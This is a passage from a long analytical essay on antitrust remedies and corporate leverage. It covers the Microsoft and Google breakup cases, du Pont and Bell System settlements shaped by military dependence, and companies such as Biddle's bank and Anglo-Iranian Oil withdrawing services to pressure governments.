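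The appeals court threw out the breakup because Jackson had held no hearing for evidence on the remedy, had not explained it adequately, and had based it on violations that the appeals court partly rejected. He had also talked to journalists about the case, so the court gave it to another judge. But eWeek reported that the court declined to subject his findings of fact to extra scrutiny. Nobody ever tested in court how to divide Microsoft's staff, contracts and products. In September 2001 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek a breakup or pursue the tying charge.

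Microsoft's advantage in knowledge served it better under the conduct order that followed. *Scrambled Eggs and Paralyzed Policy*, by the economists Kwoka and Valletti, recounts that the five-year order gave Microsoft three years to document how its servers communicated with desktop computers, so that rivals could connect too. Only Microsoft could write this documentation. It made little progress, even after the court's technical committee drew up a timetable, and it told the court that it was having trouble finding competent employees. Nine and a half years after the order began, the Justice Department and the other parties accepted the work as "substantially complete" with hundreds of technical issues unresolved.

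### Google and Chrome

Google's first case was about its search engine. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, of the same Washington court, found that the company had illegally kept a monopoly through exclusive contracts with Apple, Mozilla and makers of Android phones, according to Digiday's *Google won't have to sell Chrome, after ruling in search antitrust trial*. The government asked him to make Google sell Chrome, the browser many people use to reach its search engine.

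Mehta refused on 2 September 2025. According to a summary from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, he also rejected a complete ban on payments for distribution. But he ordered Google to disclose information about its search index, share some user data with rivals and supply them with search results, and he set up a technical committee to help with enforcement.

In the passages that Google later quoted in its other case, Mehta required proof of a "significant causal connection" between the illegal contracts and the monopoly before he would order a sale. His own earlier finding that the contracts had contributed significantly to the monopoly was not enough. Google had also won customers lawfully with a good product. He concluded that "wisdom counsels against adopting radical structural relief".

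The court has since entered a final judgment. Google has appealed the ruling that it is an illegal monopolist, according to techyes' *Us v google search antitrust case updates*, which copies The Verge's coverage. The two sides also disagree about what the order requires. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports Google's complaint that officials want measures beyond what the court intended.

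### Google and the AdX exchange

The second case was about advertisements on other companies' websites. When somebody opens a news page, the publisher's ad server chooses which advertisement to show, and an ad exchange runs an auction among advertisers while the page loads. Google owns a leading product of each kind, the ad server DFP and the exchange AdX. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, of a federal court in Virginia, ruled that Google had broken the law by monopolising both markets and tying the two products together.

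The government wanted Google to sell AdX, publish the code that makes DFP's final choice in an auction, and possibly sell the rest of DFP later. Google argued that AdX was too tightly integrated with its other products to be separated. In its brief after the remedies trial, Google (2025) said the government's lead technical expert had testified that Google's engineers understood the products better than he did. It also said that only one software engineering expert had defended the government's plan, and that this expert had spent only 15 hours with the source code and had not reviewed the code that joins AdX to DFP. Google said the system handles 55 million requests a second and "absolutely has to keep working".

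This account of the testimony comes from a brief Google wrote to win the case, but the concession it describes is believable. Felten had said much the same about Microsoft, and in that case it supported separation, because a company that knows its product so well should be able to divide it. Google instead argued that this knowledge was a reason to trust its engineers when they said dividing the product was a bad idea. Both inferences have some merit. Google's engineers probably do know best how to separate AdX, but they work for a company that would lose from the separation.

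Brinkema rejected all the proposed sales in a two-page order on 2 September 2026, according to PPC Land's *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026). The court unsealed her full opinion two weeks later. She called divestiture "neither realistic nor needed", as quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. Montoya (2026), a critic, gives the most detailed account of her reasons in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*.

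Brinkema thought a breakup would be too complex and would demand too much work from Google, when rules on sharing data and connecting to rivals could achieve the same thing. She also did not want to disrupt the market. She gave little weight to the government's evidence that Google tended to replace each abandoned tactic with a new one and had violated remedies in other countries. In her view, a court does not order a sale just to be certain a company will have no motive to break the law again.

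She also criticised the government for having no committed buyer. Interested companies had testified that they could not commit before examining the business, which is normal for an acquisition. In Krupp's case the lack of a buyer delayed a sale the Allies had already ordered, but here it helped prevent the order. A buyer can hardly examine a business closely until the owner has to open its books, so few divestitures of this kind will qualify if courts require a commitment first. Brinkema also had a more specific worry. According to Digiday, she remarked during the trial that an obvious candidate such as Microsoft would face its own antitrust review.

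Brinkema agreed with Google that courts do not order divestiture for unlawful tying. Google argued in its brief that courts had ordered it only when the offence was a combination of companies, such as an unlawful merger or a conspiracy, and that in tying cases they had told the company to deal fairly. In 1947, for example, the Supreme Court let a firm that had tied its salt to its salt machines keep the machines, as long as it offered them on non-discriminatory terms. Google had acquired part of this business by buying DoubleClick and Admeld, but Brinkema had ruled in 2025 that the government failed to show those purchases were anticompetitive. NewsNation's *Google's digital ad network declared an illegal monopoly* noted at the time that this ruling might help Google resist a sale.

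This rule gives a company a reason to combine products through engineering. A court may make the company sell a competitor it bought illegally, but the company can expect to keep two of its own products even if it tied them together illegally.

Brinkema's last reason was artificial intelligence. She accepted that AI had changed advertising technology less than search, but thought "imminent industry disruptions caused by AI" could overtake a long effort to dismantle Google's business. Mehta had also treated AI as a source of new competition for Google, and Montoya argues that events since then have gone the other way. New technology does sometimes make an antitrust order obsolete, but if a judge relies on that prediction and it is wrong, the monopolist stays in place.

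Under the ruling, DFP must work with other exchanges as it does with AdX and give them the same real-time data. Publishers no longer have to use AdX to reach Google's advertisers. A monitor and a technical committee will check compliance. The rules last six years, as Google proposed. Montoya reports that the government had asked for fifteen, while PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* (2026) gives ten for the conduct rules. Six years is not long if Google complies as slowly as Microsoft did.

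Brinkema gave the two sides thirty days to submit a joint final judgment. The Justice Department called the ruling "a significant victory" but did not rule out appealing her refusal to order a breakup, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Google had said in 2025 that it would appeal the finding of liability.

Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts three failed attempts by US antitrust agencies to break up large technology companies. The third was the FTC's suit to make Meta undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025 the judge ruled that the FTC had not proved that Meta held a monopoly, so the case ended before the court had to decide on a remedy or whether the products could be separated.

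### Were the judges right?

There is a good case for both Google rulings that doesn't depend on believing everything Google's engineers said. Felten only had to show that a separation was possible, but Brinkema had to predict whether a live auction system would keep working for thousands of publishers while it moved to an unknown owner. If she was wrong, people who had done nothing illegal would be harmed. According to AdExchanger's *Google won't have to break up its ad tech business*, she was concerned about what would happen to small publishers, who use DFP for free.

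Another argument for conduct rules was that they could start sooner than a divestiture. A court would almost certainly have suspended a divestiture during the appeal, and Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* (2025) estimated that appeals could take 18 to 30 months and delay any sale until well into 2028. By Google's account, even the government's lead economist agreed under questioning from the judge that divestiture would be unnecessary if the conduct rules were well made and well enforced. Phillips's point about supervising breakups also applies, since AdX and DFP would have had to keep exchanging bids after a sale.

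The economist's answer depends on a large "if", and on this point Kwoka and Valletti, who wrote before either Google ruling, disagree with the judges' approach. They point out that companies frequently sell or spin off parts of themselves and that governments have successfully split up telephone and electricity businesses, although people often compare breaking up a merged company to unscrambling eggs. The five largest American technology companies made about 900 acquisitions in twenty years, and these leave "fault lines" along which a company could be separated again. Kwoka and Valletti ask whether a breakup, even if expensive and imperfect, would work better than the realistic alternative, which is usually a set of conduct rules.

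They think a company's greater knowledge of its own technology weakens conduct rules more than it weakens breakups. The company can find ways around a rule that officials didn't think of and often can't observe. After the European Commission found that Google favoured its own shopping service, it let Google choose how to treat rivals equally. Google auctioned places in its search results and entered its own shopping unit as a bidder. The unit won most of the auctions. It was supposed to make a profit on its bids, but outsiders couldn't trace the money well enough to check whether it did.

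I find this part of their argument convincing in general terms, but their evidence for easy separation is weaker.

Voluntary spin-offs show that separation is technically possible, but the company chooses the division and the timing, and its engineers want the separation to work. A court that orders a breakup has to rely on engineers whose employer hopes it will fail. Kwoka and Valletti also make an exception for the core platforms of the large technology companies. They expect that if a government split one, the forces that produced a single dominant firm would soon produce another, so they would regulate the platform and separate only the businesses around it.

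Courts have tried to make companies use their knowledge on the government's behalf. Jackson told Microsoft to draft its own breakup plan, which would have put its engineers to work on the problem. But the Commission's experience with Google suggests that a company will draft whatever suits it. A court can guard against this by giving independent experts enough access to judge the plan. Felten had the Windows code for about a month before Microsoft received his program, and for longer before he testified. The government's expert in the AdX case had only 15 hours, if Google's figure is right.

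## Companies the armed forces depended on

Judge Brinkema refused to break up Google's advertising business partly to protect its customers, the publishers. A government has more reason to hesitate when its own armed forces are among the customers. A justice department seeks a breakup to restore competition, which may take years to help anybody. Officials in the defence department want their next delivery of gunpowder, or a telephone line that will work in a nuclear war, and they will get the blame if a breakup interrupts the supply. The two departments can end up on opposite sides even if both act in good faith.

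A company can use this disagreement. Its engineers already work with military officers, so it can easily explain to them how a breakup might disrupt that work. If the officers agree, the prosecutors will hear the objection from their own government and find it harder to dismiss than if it came from the company's lawyers.

The United States has depended on many companies in this way, including SpaceX, but two antitrust cases show in detail how the dependence affected a legal outcome. In 1912, the explosives maker du Pont gave up much of its civilian business but kept all of its military powder business. The Bell System, which ran most American telephones, avoided a breakup in 1956 with the Pentagon's help, then agreed to one in 1982 although the Pentagon had objected again.

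### Du Pont's monopoly of military powder

In 1872 seven American manufacturers, including du Pont, formed the Gunpowder Trade Association. The association fixed prices and fined members who broke its rules, according to the U.S. Circuit Court for the District of Delaware (1911). When new firms appeared, the members sold powder below cost in the newcomers' territory until most of them joined the association or sold out.

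In 1897 American explosives producers agreed with European ones to divide the world between them. *Trust Dissolution* (Thompson, 1919) reports that the Europeans promised never to quote the US government a lower price than the Americans had fixed, and the Americans made the same promise about foreign governments. The agreement lasted until 1906, so it was in force throughout the 1898 war with Spain.

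Three members of the du Pont family took over the firm in 1902 and began to replace these agreements with outright ownership. By 1907, according to *The Powder Trust, 1872-1912* (Stevens, 1912), du Pont and one of its subsidiaries had bought shares in more than a hundred companies and dissolved 64 of them. One purchase was the International Smokeless Powder and Chemical Company, which sold smokeless powder for guns to the army and navy. Du Pont then controlled all the military smokeless powder made in the United States, except what the government made itself. Its shares of the civilian markets for powder and dynamite were between 64% and 73%.

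In 1906 Robert Waddell, a former du Pont employee who now owned a powder company, accused du Pont of using this monopoly to cheat the government, according to the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Gunpowder Industry*. As a competitor, Waddell stood to gain from the accusation, but du Pont's monopoly was real. The Justice Department sued du Pont on 30 July 1907.

The judges ruled against du Pont in June 1911, five weeks after the Supreme Court upheld the breakup of Standard Oil. They ordered the combination to dissolve, but not immediately. Stopping its business at once, they wrote, "might be attended with very disastrous consequences", because the defendants supplied the government with military powder and, the judges understood, with explosives for digging the Panama Canal. At this point the judges wanted only to give the defendants a reasonable time to adjust, and had not said that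 the military business should stay in one company.

The judges also could not restore the old competitors, because du Pont had dissolved so many of them and absorbed their factories. They asked both sides to propose a plan, but a hearing in March 1912 ended without agreement.

### The decree of 13 June 1912

The plan that the court finally adopted came from the government, and the defendants did not object to it, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware's *Final Decree* (1912). Du Pont had to transfer factories to two new companies, which took the names Hercules and Atlas. Counted by product, the factories ended up as follows:

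| Factories making | Hercules | Atlas | Du Pont |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamite | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Black blasting powder | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Black sporting powder | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Smokeless sporting powder | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Smokeless powder for the government | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Du Pont kept the two factories that made powder for the government, at Carney's Point and Haskell in New Jersey. Both also made smokeless sporting powder.

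In other respects the decree was stricter than the one against Standard Oil. Du Pont had to give the new companies working capital and, where feasible, a fair share of its long-term contracts. For at least five years it had to open its trade records to them and let them use its research facilities on reasonable terms. The three companies could not share directors or buy one another's stock during that time. If du Pont had not carried out the plan by 15 December 1912, the court could ban the defendants' products from interstate trade or appoint a receiver, though it could also grant more time.

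According to Thompson, the court left the military powder business with du Pont because the judges thought that dividing it among competitors would damage the practical and scientific cooperation between the government and the company, and make the results less certain and efficient. Thompson adds that the government could control the price it paid because it ran its own powder factories. Those factories make the monopoly less alarming, but they also weaken the case for leaving it alone, since they gave the government a second source of powder and people who knew how to make it.

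It isn't clear whether army or navy officers asked for this exception, since neither the decree nor Thompson names one who did. In December 1934, when the Senate was investigating the arms trade, du Pont's spokesmen said the company had stayed in the powder business only because high government officials had pleaded with it to, according to Star (Christchurch)'s *Arms Investigation* (1934). But they were defending du Pont against senators who accused it of helping to arm potential enemies, and the report does not connect the plea with the 1912 decree. The court's reason could well have come from military officers, but it could also have come from du Pont's lawyers.

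The court also had to deal with the weakness of the Standard Oil dissolution, in which the same people ended up owning all the successors. It did so by taking away some of their votes:

1. Hercules and Atlas paid du Pont for the factories half in bonds and half in their own stock.
2. Du Pont passed all of that stock, and half of the bonds or the money from selling them, to its own stockholders.
3. Each of the 27 remaining defendants, twelve companies and fifteen people, received half of their shares with votes and half without.
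4. A non-voting share could become a voting share if a defendant sold it to somebody other than another defendant or a defendant's wife or child, or if it passed to a new owner when a defendant died.

If the defendants together had been due 60% of the stock in Hercules, and everyone else had received only voting shares, then for every 100 shares the defendants would have had 30 votes and the other stockholders 40. That would have given the defendants about 43% of the vote. They would have kept a majority only if they were due more than two-thirds of the stock.

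Even 43% is usually enough to control a company if the other stockholders are scattered and don't act together. In a later article that Thompson quotes, Stevens also pointed out that a defendant could sell non-voting shares to someone secretly acting for him, and the shares would then regain their votes. He thought the court should have prohibited such exchanges for at least five years. The defendants could buy more stock from each other at any time, and from anyone else after three years.

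The First World War began before anyone could tell whether the three companies would compete. European governments wanted more explosives than the industry had ever made, and many new firms entered the industry. Du Pont supplied much of the Allied armies' smokeless powder and explosives, according to Hagley's *Company Chronology*. The court had let Du Pont keep the whole of a business that the war made very profitable.

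The war also helped other companies facing antitrust suits. Thompson wrote in his preface that the government had suspended prosecutions of trusts until the fighting ended. Cases against the United States Steel Corporation and the International Harvester Company, which made farm machinery, were awaiting Supreme Court decisions when he finished his manuscript. Under a general suspension, officials don't have to decide which companies the war effort needs, so it can protect companies the army could easily do without.

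### How the Bell System kept Western Electric

The Bell System consisted of American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), its local telephone companies, its manufacturer Western Electric, and Bell Laboratories. On 14 January 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T and Western Electric for monopolising telephone equipment. The department wanted AT&T to give up Western Electric and license its patents to everyone on equal terms. It also wanted to split Western Electric into three companies, according to History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit*.

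For the next seven years almost nothing happened in court. AT&T filed an answer, and in late 1951 the government asked for documents, which AT&T was still producing in 1953. The company was much more active outside court. Judge Harold Greene, who presided over a later suit against AT&T, recounted these events in his August 1982 opinion, *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co.*, drawing mainly on a 1959 report by a House of Representatives committee.

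AT&T had become very important to the armed forces. It built missiles and managed Sandia, the nuclear weapons laboratory, and it would soon get a large contract for SAGE, a computerised air defence system. On 28 February 1952 the president of Bell Laboratories, M. J. Kelly, met the Secretary of Defense, Robert Lovett, to seek his help in persuading the Justice Department to suspend the lawsuit until the Korean War ended, but the Attorney General refused.

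AT&T tried again after President Eisenhower took office in January 1953. The new antitrust chief, Stanley Barnes, had inherited 144 active cases and wanted to settle as many as he could. On 27 June AT&T's general counsel, T. B. Price, spoke to the new Attorney General, Herbert Brownell, at a conference of judges in West Virginia. According to Price's memorandum, Brownell favoured finding some way to "get rid of the case". He also told Price that the company could easily pick out a few practices to give up "with no real injury" to its business.

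Price worked for AT&T and wrote the memorandum more than eight months after the conversation, so Brownell may not have used those words. An Attorney General may also have good reasons to drop a case his predecessors brought. But if Price's account is roughly right, Brownell told AT&T, the defendant, that it could choose its own remedy and that the remedy need not harm the company.

Soon afterwards AT&T asked the Defense Department to intervene again. With the war nearly over, it now wanted a settlement that let it keep Western Electric, not just a delay until the war ended. The new Secretary of Defense, Charles Wilson, sent Brownell a hand-delivered letter, dated 10 July 1953, that AT&T had written. In it he warned that separating Western Electric would break up an organisation essential to critical defence projects and would "be contrary to the vital interests of the Nation".

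The warning may still have been true. AT&T did do this work, and it probably knew better than Wilson how a breakup would affect the work. But Brownell needed an independent opinion on whether the armed forces could manage without a unified Bell System, and a letter drafted by the defendant was not independent.

The Justice Department did not get a frank opinion from AT&T's regulator either. In late 1955 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for advice. Bernard Strassburg, an FCC staff lawyer, admitted in a draft reply that the commission did not know whether Western Electric's prices were as low as competition would have made them. He also wrote that the commission's powers depended on its resources, implying that it had too few. The commissioners removed both passages before sending the reply.

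The two sides settled in December 1955, and the court in New Jersey approved the consent decree on 24 January 1956 after a brief hearing. AT&T kept Western Electric and its share of Bell Laboratories. The judge said he could "unhesitatingly accept" the Attorney General's word that the settlement was in the public interest.

### What the 1956 decree achieved

The decree did limit the Bell System in some ways. AT&T could provide only public communications services, and Western Electric could make equipment only for the Bell System and the government. The exception for the government let Western Electric continue its military work. According to Greene's summary of the terms, AT&T also had to license its patents to all applicants, but could generally charge reasonable royalties.

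Patent licensing was the one important demand from 1949 that the government won. *Business Week*, quoted in History of Computer Communications, described the settlement as a trade in which the government gave up splitting Western Electric in return for the patent terms it thought necessary to weaken AT&T's position.

According to History of Computer Communications, the licensing terms probably did not change AT&T's behaviour very much. The company already licensed its patents freely and had worked to spread some of its inventions, including the transistor, the small electronic switch on which modern computers depend. The legal duty still helped manufacturers, who no longer had to rely on AT&T's goodwill to get a licence. But a licence did not bring them any customers, because the local Bell companies still belonged to the same group as Western Electric and could go on buying their equipment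 from it.

The limits on AT&T's business turned out to matter more to the company than the patent terms. In 1956 AT&T could easily accept these limits because it had no wish to leave the telephone business. By the 1970s computers and telephone networks were merging, and the decree kept AT&T out of much of the new market.

### The Pentagon's objections in 1981

On 20 November 1974 the Justice Department sued AT&T again. It argued that AT&T used its control of the telephone network to keep out competitors and subsidised its other businesses with income from its monopoly services (Gilroy, 1984, *The American Telephone and Telegraph Company Divestiture*). This time the government wanted AT&T to give up both its local telephone companies and Western Electric.

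Early disputes halted the exchange of evidence in the case for more than thirty months. In 1978 the court ordered both sides to file increasingly precise statements of what they intended to prove, and they then agreed on as many facts as possible. The issues still contested made up 82 episodes, many of them large enough to be antitrust cases in their own right. The trial opened on 15 January 1981, five days before Ronald Reagan became president, and then paused for settlement talks.

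Reagan's Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, wrote to the Attorney General on 21 February that much of the system for commanding America's nuclear weapons depended on AT&T's network, and that no other network in the country could provide the service. He asked the Justice Department not to accept any divestiture that would disrupt it. *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (Bolling, 1983) gives the most detailed account of what followed. Bolling, an army colonel who had managed military communications, sympathised with the Pentagon. Weinberger then told a Senate committee that he had urged the Attorney General to dismiss the suit. On 8 April his deputy, Frank Carlucci, confirmed in writing that this was the Pentagon's position.

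Weinberger asked for more than Wilson had in 1953. Wilson had written in favour of a settlement that preserved Western Electric, while Weinberger wanted the government to drop a case that had already reached trial.

The Attorney General, William French Smith, and his deputy both had past connections with AT&T and had withdrawn from the case. The decision therefore fell to William Baxter, the head of the Antitrust Division. Baxter told reporters that he took the Pentagon's concern seriously but did not intend to "fold up my tent and go away". He promised to "litigate it to the eyeballs". He also said that the government could break up AT&T and still meet the military's needs through the terms of the divestiture.

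Pentagon staff then wrote a detailed assessment, with help from AT&T and other companies, and sent it to the Justice Department on 30 June. The staff argued that the armed forces relied on a single company to plan the network, set its technical standards and repair it after an attack or disaster. They warned that if separate companies took over, nobody would have enough reason to plan for the whole network in advance. They predicted "a lethal long-term effect" and said that no contract could make up for the loss.

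AT&T's lawyers produced this assessment as evidence at the trial. Greene at first criticised the Pentagon for dealing with the defendant. After a separate hearing he admitted the assessment, because he concluded that it reflected views the Pentagon had long held. He was probably right, since the Pentagon had depended on AT&T for decades and its officers could have reached the same conclusions without the company's help.

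The trial continued anyway. The government presented nearly a hundred witnesses, and on 11 September Greene refused AT&T's request to dismiss the case. AT&T called about 250 witnesses and had almost finished when the two sides announced a settlement on 8 January 1982.

### Why AT&T accepted a breakup

AT&T agreed to give up its 22 local telephone companies, about three-quarters of its assets. In return, the government let it keep Western Electric, Bell Laboratories and its long-distance network, and cancelled the 1956 decree. AT&T could now sell computers and other new products, and would no longer have to subsidise local service from its long-distance income.

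The settlement that had saved the Bell System in 1956 also gave AT&T a reason to break it up in 1982. By then, AT&T had more to fear from the court as well. In 1953 the government had barely begun to gather evidence, but by January 1982 it had presented its whole case to Judge Greene, who had refused to dismiss it. Bolling thinks Greene could have ordered AT&T to give up Western Electric and Bell Laboratories if the trial had continued. The government could also have lost, and according to Bolling the two sides had already spent an estimated $365 million on the case.

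The Pentagon's argument now had less influence on the result. In 1953 the Attorney General had wanted to get rid of the case, and Wilson's letter gave him a respectable reason. Baxter wanted to win, and he had a specific theory of the harm, which was that a company with a local monopoly should not compete in businesses that depended on that monopoly. He could therefore let AT&T keep Western Electric, which Wilson had tried to protect, and still get the separation he cared about most.

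The two sides tried to avoid a full review of their agreement. They filed it in New Jersey as a change to the 1956 decree, and another judge approved it three days later after a brief hearing. They then argued that the Tunney Act, which requires public comment and a judge's approval before an antitrust settlement takes effect, did not apply. Greene called this reasoning "disingenuous". The case came back to his court, and more than 600 people and organisations sent comments. Greene required several changes, including letting the local companies publish the Yellow Pages and sell telephones.

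AT&T's lobbying in the 1950s now counted against it. In his opinion, Greene described Wilson's letter and noted who had written it. He wrote that the Justice and Defense departments' cooperation with AT&T since the 1950s did "not instill confidence" that they were concerned only with the public interest. He therefore kept the power to supervise the breakup himself rather than leave enforcement to the Justice Department alone.

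### Defence communications after the separation

The settlement made some provision for the Pentagon. The local companies had to create a central organisation to serve as a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. Until September 1987, AT&T, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories also had to give priority to the research, equipment and other support that the local companies needed to carry out the settlement.

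The Pentagon thought this was too vague, and complained in April 1982 that nobody had said what resources the central organisation would have, or whether it could give orders to the local companies in an emergency. The Justice Department gave the subject about a third of a page in a 142-page response to public comments. Greene took it more seriously. He called the questions of resources, funding and authority legitimate, and said he would look at them when AT&T submitted its plan for the breakup. AT&T's chairman, Charles Brown, separately promised the Secretary of Defense that the company would meet the military's needs.

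The Bell System broke up on 1 January 1984. Seven regional companies took over local service, and each owned a seventh of a new organisation called Bell Communications Research, which did technical work for all of them and served as their contact point for national security, emergencies and disasters. Gilroy reported that the organisation had a budget of $878 million for 1984 and expected to have about 8,000 employees by the end of the year. The Pentagon still had to deal with more suppliers and do more of the planning that AT&T had once done for it.

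Bolling finished his book in August 1983, so his warnings about the separation were predictions. He expected it to weaken the network and to require more staff and money at the Pentagon. But he thought competition might eventually give the armed forces better communications than AT&T had provided, if they learned to buy from several companies and made those companies agree on common technical standards.

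## Withdrawing a service to put pressure on a government

Some companies have tried to change a government's mind by stopping a service or threatening to. The president of a bank tried it against Andrew Jackson in 1833, and Meta is still trying it in Canada. AT&T never threatened to switch off the Pentagon's communications, though the Pentagon worried about how a breakup of the Bell System would affect them. Sometimes a shutdown is mainly a message to users, as TikTok's brief one in the United States was in January 2025. In the cases below, the company hoped the damage itself would change the government's mind.

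### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a cutoff costs the public *c* dollars a day and a substitute takes *T* days to arrive. Holding out until then costs *c* × *T* dollars. A government that weighs only this cost against the value *V* it puts on its order gives in when *c* × *T* is greater than *V*.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the cutoff costs $10 million a day and the order is worth $2 billion to the government. The total cost of the cutoff reaches $2 billion after 200 days. If a substitute takes 400 days, holding out costs $4 billion and the government gives in. If it takes 150 days, holding out costs $1.5 billion and the government stands firm.

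The company loses money too, and whether its threat is credible depends on how much. Say it gives up $8 million a day in sales, and obeying the order would cost it $1 billion. After 125 days it has lost as much as it hoped to save. If the government expects the company to give in then, it expects to lose only $1.25 billion, so it can hold out even though the substitute is 400 days away. A government that holds out loses money until the substitute is ready or the company gives in, whichever comes first. If the company loses nothing by withdrawing the service, it can wait indefinitely, and the government has only the substitute to rely on.

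Real disputes are more complicated. *V* includes the precedent that giving in would set, whose value nobody can measure. The people harmed by the withdrawal may blame the company rather than the government. A government can also add to the company's losses, for example by freezing its bank accounts, and the company may find an ally that adds to the government's losses.

### Biddle's contraction of credit

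The Second Bank of the United States was a mostly private company with a federal charter that ran until 1836. It held the federal government's deposits and issued a currency that people accepted across the country. The Minneapolis Fed's *The Monster of Chestnut Street* describes it as a de facto central bank under its president, Nicholas Biddle. President Andrew Jackson thought the Bank was unconstitutional and far too powerful. In July 1832 Congress passed a bill to renew the Bank's charter early, and Jackson vetoed it. The Bank's supporters hoped the veto would make him lose that autumn's election, but he won, as the Lehrman Institute's *Andrew Jackson, Banks, and the Panic of 1837* recounts.

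In September 1833 Jackson ordered the Treasury to send federal revenue to selected state banks, which became known as "pet" banks, instead of the Bank. He had to find a new Treasury secretary before anyone would carry out the order. According to the encyclopedia article *Bank War*, he moved quickly because he feared that Biddle would retaliate.

Biddle pressed for a new charter by raising interest rates, making fewer loans and calling in debts. According to Economic Historian's *Nicholas Biddle and the Bank War*, state banks and merchants that borrowed from the Bank then had to tighten their own lending, and the manufacturers and farmers who relied on them had to repay at once, produce less, or both. The slump lasted from the autumn of 1833 to the summer of 1834. The Bank's loans fell from about $62 million at the start of 1833 to about $55 million a year later.

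Some of this was ordinary prudence. The Bank was losing its largest depositor, so it had to lend less, and its charter had under three years to run, so it had to start collecting its loans. Economic Historian describes reducing risk and building up reserves as Biddle's main course, but notes evidence that he also wanted to hurt people enough to convince them that they needed a national bank. The best evidence is a letter from January 1834 in which he wrote that "nothing but the evidence of suffering abroad will produce any effect in Congress", meaning suffering outside Washington. Even Bray Hammond, a historian who admired the Bank, thought that Biddle had kept up the pressure for longer than its safety required. A reasonable reading is that Biddle first acted to protect the Bank, then kept going because he thought the distress was helping him.

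The contraction helped the Bank for a while. Businessmen sent petitions to Congress, and on 28 March 1834 the Senate formally censured Jackson for removing the deposits. But Jackson told visiting delegations to take their complaints to Biddle, who had the money. In April the House of Representatives voted against renewing the charter. Merchants and bankers, the Bank's natural supporters, turned against the contraction, and the Bank had to loosen credit. By the end of 1834 there was no hope of a new charter. The federal charter expired in 1836, and the Pennsylvania bank that Biddle formed from what was left failed in 1841.

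Jackson had a partial substitute in the state banks, which could take the government's deposits almost immediately. They couldn't manage a national currency, and the country had no institution comparable to Biddle's bank for another 77 years. But Jackson was willing to go without one permanently, so he faced no deadline for giving in. Biddle was hurting the customers whose support he needed in Congress. He was also strengthening Jackson's main argument, that a private banker should not be able to do this to the economy.

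### Anglo-Iranian Oil, 1951 to 1953

The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP, had much more control over its industry than Biddle had over his. In 1950 its Iranian wells produced 700,000 barrels of oil a day, a tenth of the world's output, according to Time's *Iran's Oil* (1951). Its refinery at Abadan was the largest in the world. The company supplied a quarter of Britain's oil, including fuel for the Royal Navy, and the British government owned just over half of its shares.

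Iran nationalised its oil industry in the spring of 1951 under its new prime minister, Mohammad Mossadegh, after years of complaints that most of the profit went abroad. The company and the British government wanted the old concession back, or at least an agreement that left the company in charge. Mossadegh wanted the British technicians to stay and work for the new National Iranian Oil Company, but they refused.

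The company pulled out in stages. By 26 August it had withdrawn its last technicians from the oilfields and left 360 men at Abadan to maintain the refinery, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, *Withdrawal of Britons*. A month later Mossadegh ordered those men out too, because they would not serve the national company, in a telegram reproduced in The Mossadegh Project's *Text of Premier Mossadegh's Order (Sept. 1951)*. Britain evacuated them on 3 October, a day before his deadline. The service thus ended partly by withdrawal and partly by expulsion. The official British history, *Britain and the Abadan Crisis, 1950-51*, presents the closure as a decision Britain took under Iranian pressure, and calls it one of the heaviest decisions of any British government since the war.

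Iran expected to hire other foreigners and then train its own people to replace them. But of the countries it hoped to recruit from, only Italy agreed to supply technicians, according to doc.surf's *Abadan Crisis*. West Germany, the United States, Pakistan and three smaller European countries refused. Britain had meanwhile blocked Iran's hard-currency accounts in British banks and banned sugar and steel exports to Iran.

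Selling the oil was even harder than producing it. Anglo-Iranian threatened to sue anybody who bought it, claiming the oil was stolen, and the handful of large Western companies that controlled most of the world's tankers and refineries would not handle it. In July 1952 the Royal Navy forced an Italian tanker, the *Rose Mary*, into the British port of Aden. Iran's output fell from about 242 million barrels in 1950 to under 11 million in 1952, a drop of more than 95%. A few buyers did get oil out, but not enough to replace the old trade. In the spring of 1953 a Japanese company, Idemitsu, sent the tanker *Nissho Maru* to Abadan, and a Tokyo court rejected Anglo-Iranian's claim to the cargo.

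Anglo-Iranian could wait because it found a substitute for Iran sooner than Iran found one for the company. It raised production at its refineries in Europe, Australia and the Middle East (Norouzi, 2025, *First Full Statement On Situation In Iran*). Losing Abadan hurt at first, particularly for Britain, which had to spend scarce dollars on oil from elsewhere. The harm lessened every month, while Iran kept losing revenue.

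Mossadegh still did not give in, because he and much of the Iranian public valued control of the industry for its own sake, not only for the oil money. In August 1953, a coup that American and British intelligence officers had helped to organise overthrew his government. EBSCO identifies Kermit Roosevelt Jr. as the main CIA agent involved and General Fazlollah Zahedi as the Iranian who led the coup and became prime minister.

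The United States did not side with the company at first. President Truman's envoys tried to mediate in 1951, and his administration opposed a British invasion. The Eisenhower administration feared that the economic crisis would help Iran's communists, and that became one reason to remove Mossadegh. The boycott had done much to cause the crisis, so it contributed to his fall even though it didn't change his mind.

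In 1954 the new government signed an agreement with a consortium of Western companies. Anglo-Iranian received 40% of the consortium, American companies another 40%, and Shell and a French company the rest. Iran formally kept ownership of its oil and received half of the profits. Anglo-Iranian had lost its monopoly but regained a large share of the business Iran had nationalized.

Technical knowledge only partly explains this outcome, since Iranian staff kept part of the refinery running for the home market. Shafiee, who studied the company's Iranian operations from 1901 to 1954, stresses its alliances and its control of information as well as its machinery. Without a navy, a friendly government and the cooperation of the other oil companies, a company would have had to depend on its former customers' loyalty.

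### Meta's week without Australian news

In 2021, Meta, then called Facebook, withdrew its service just by changing what its software let people post.

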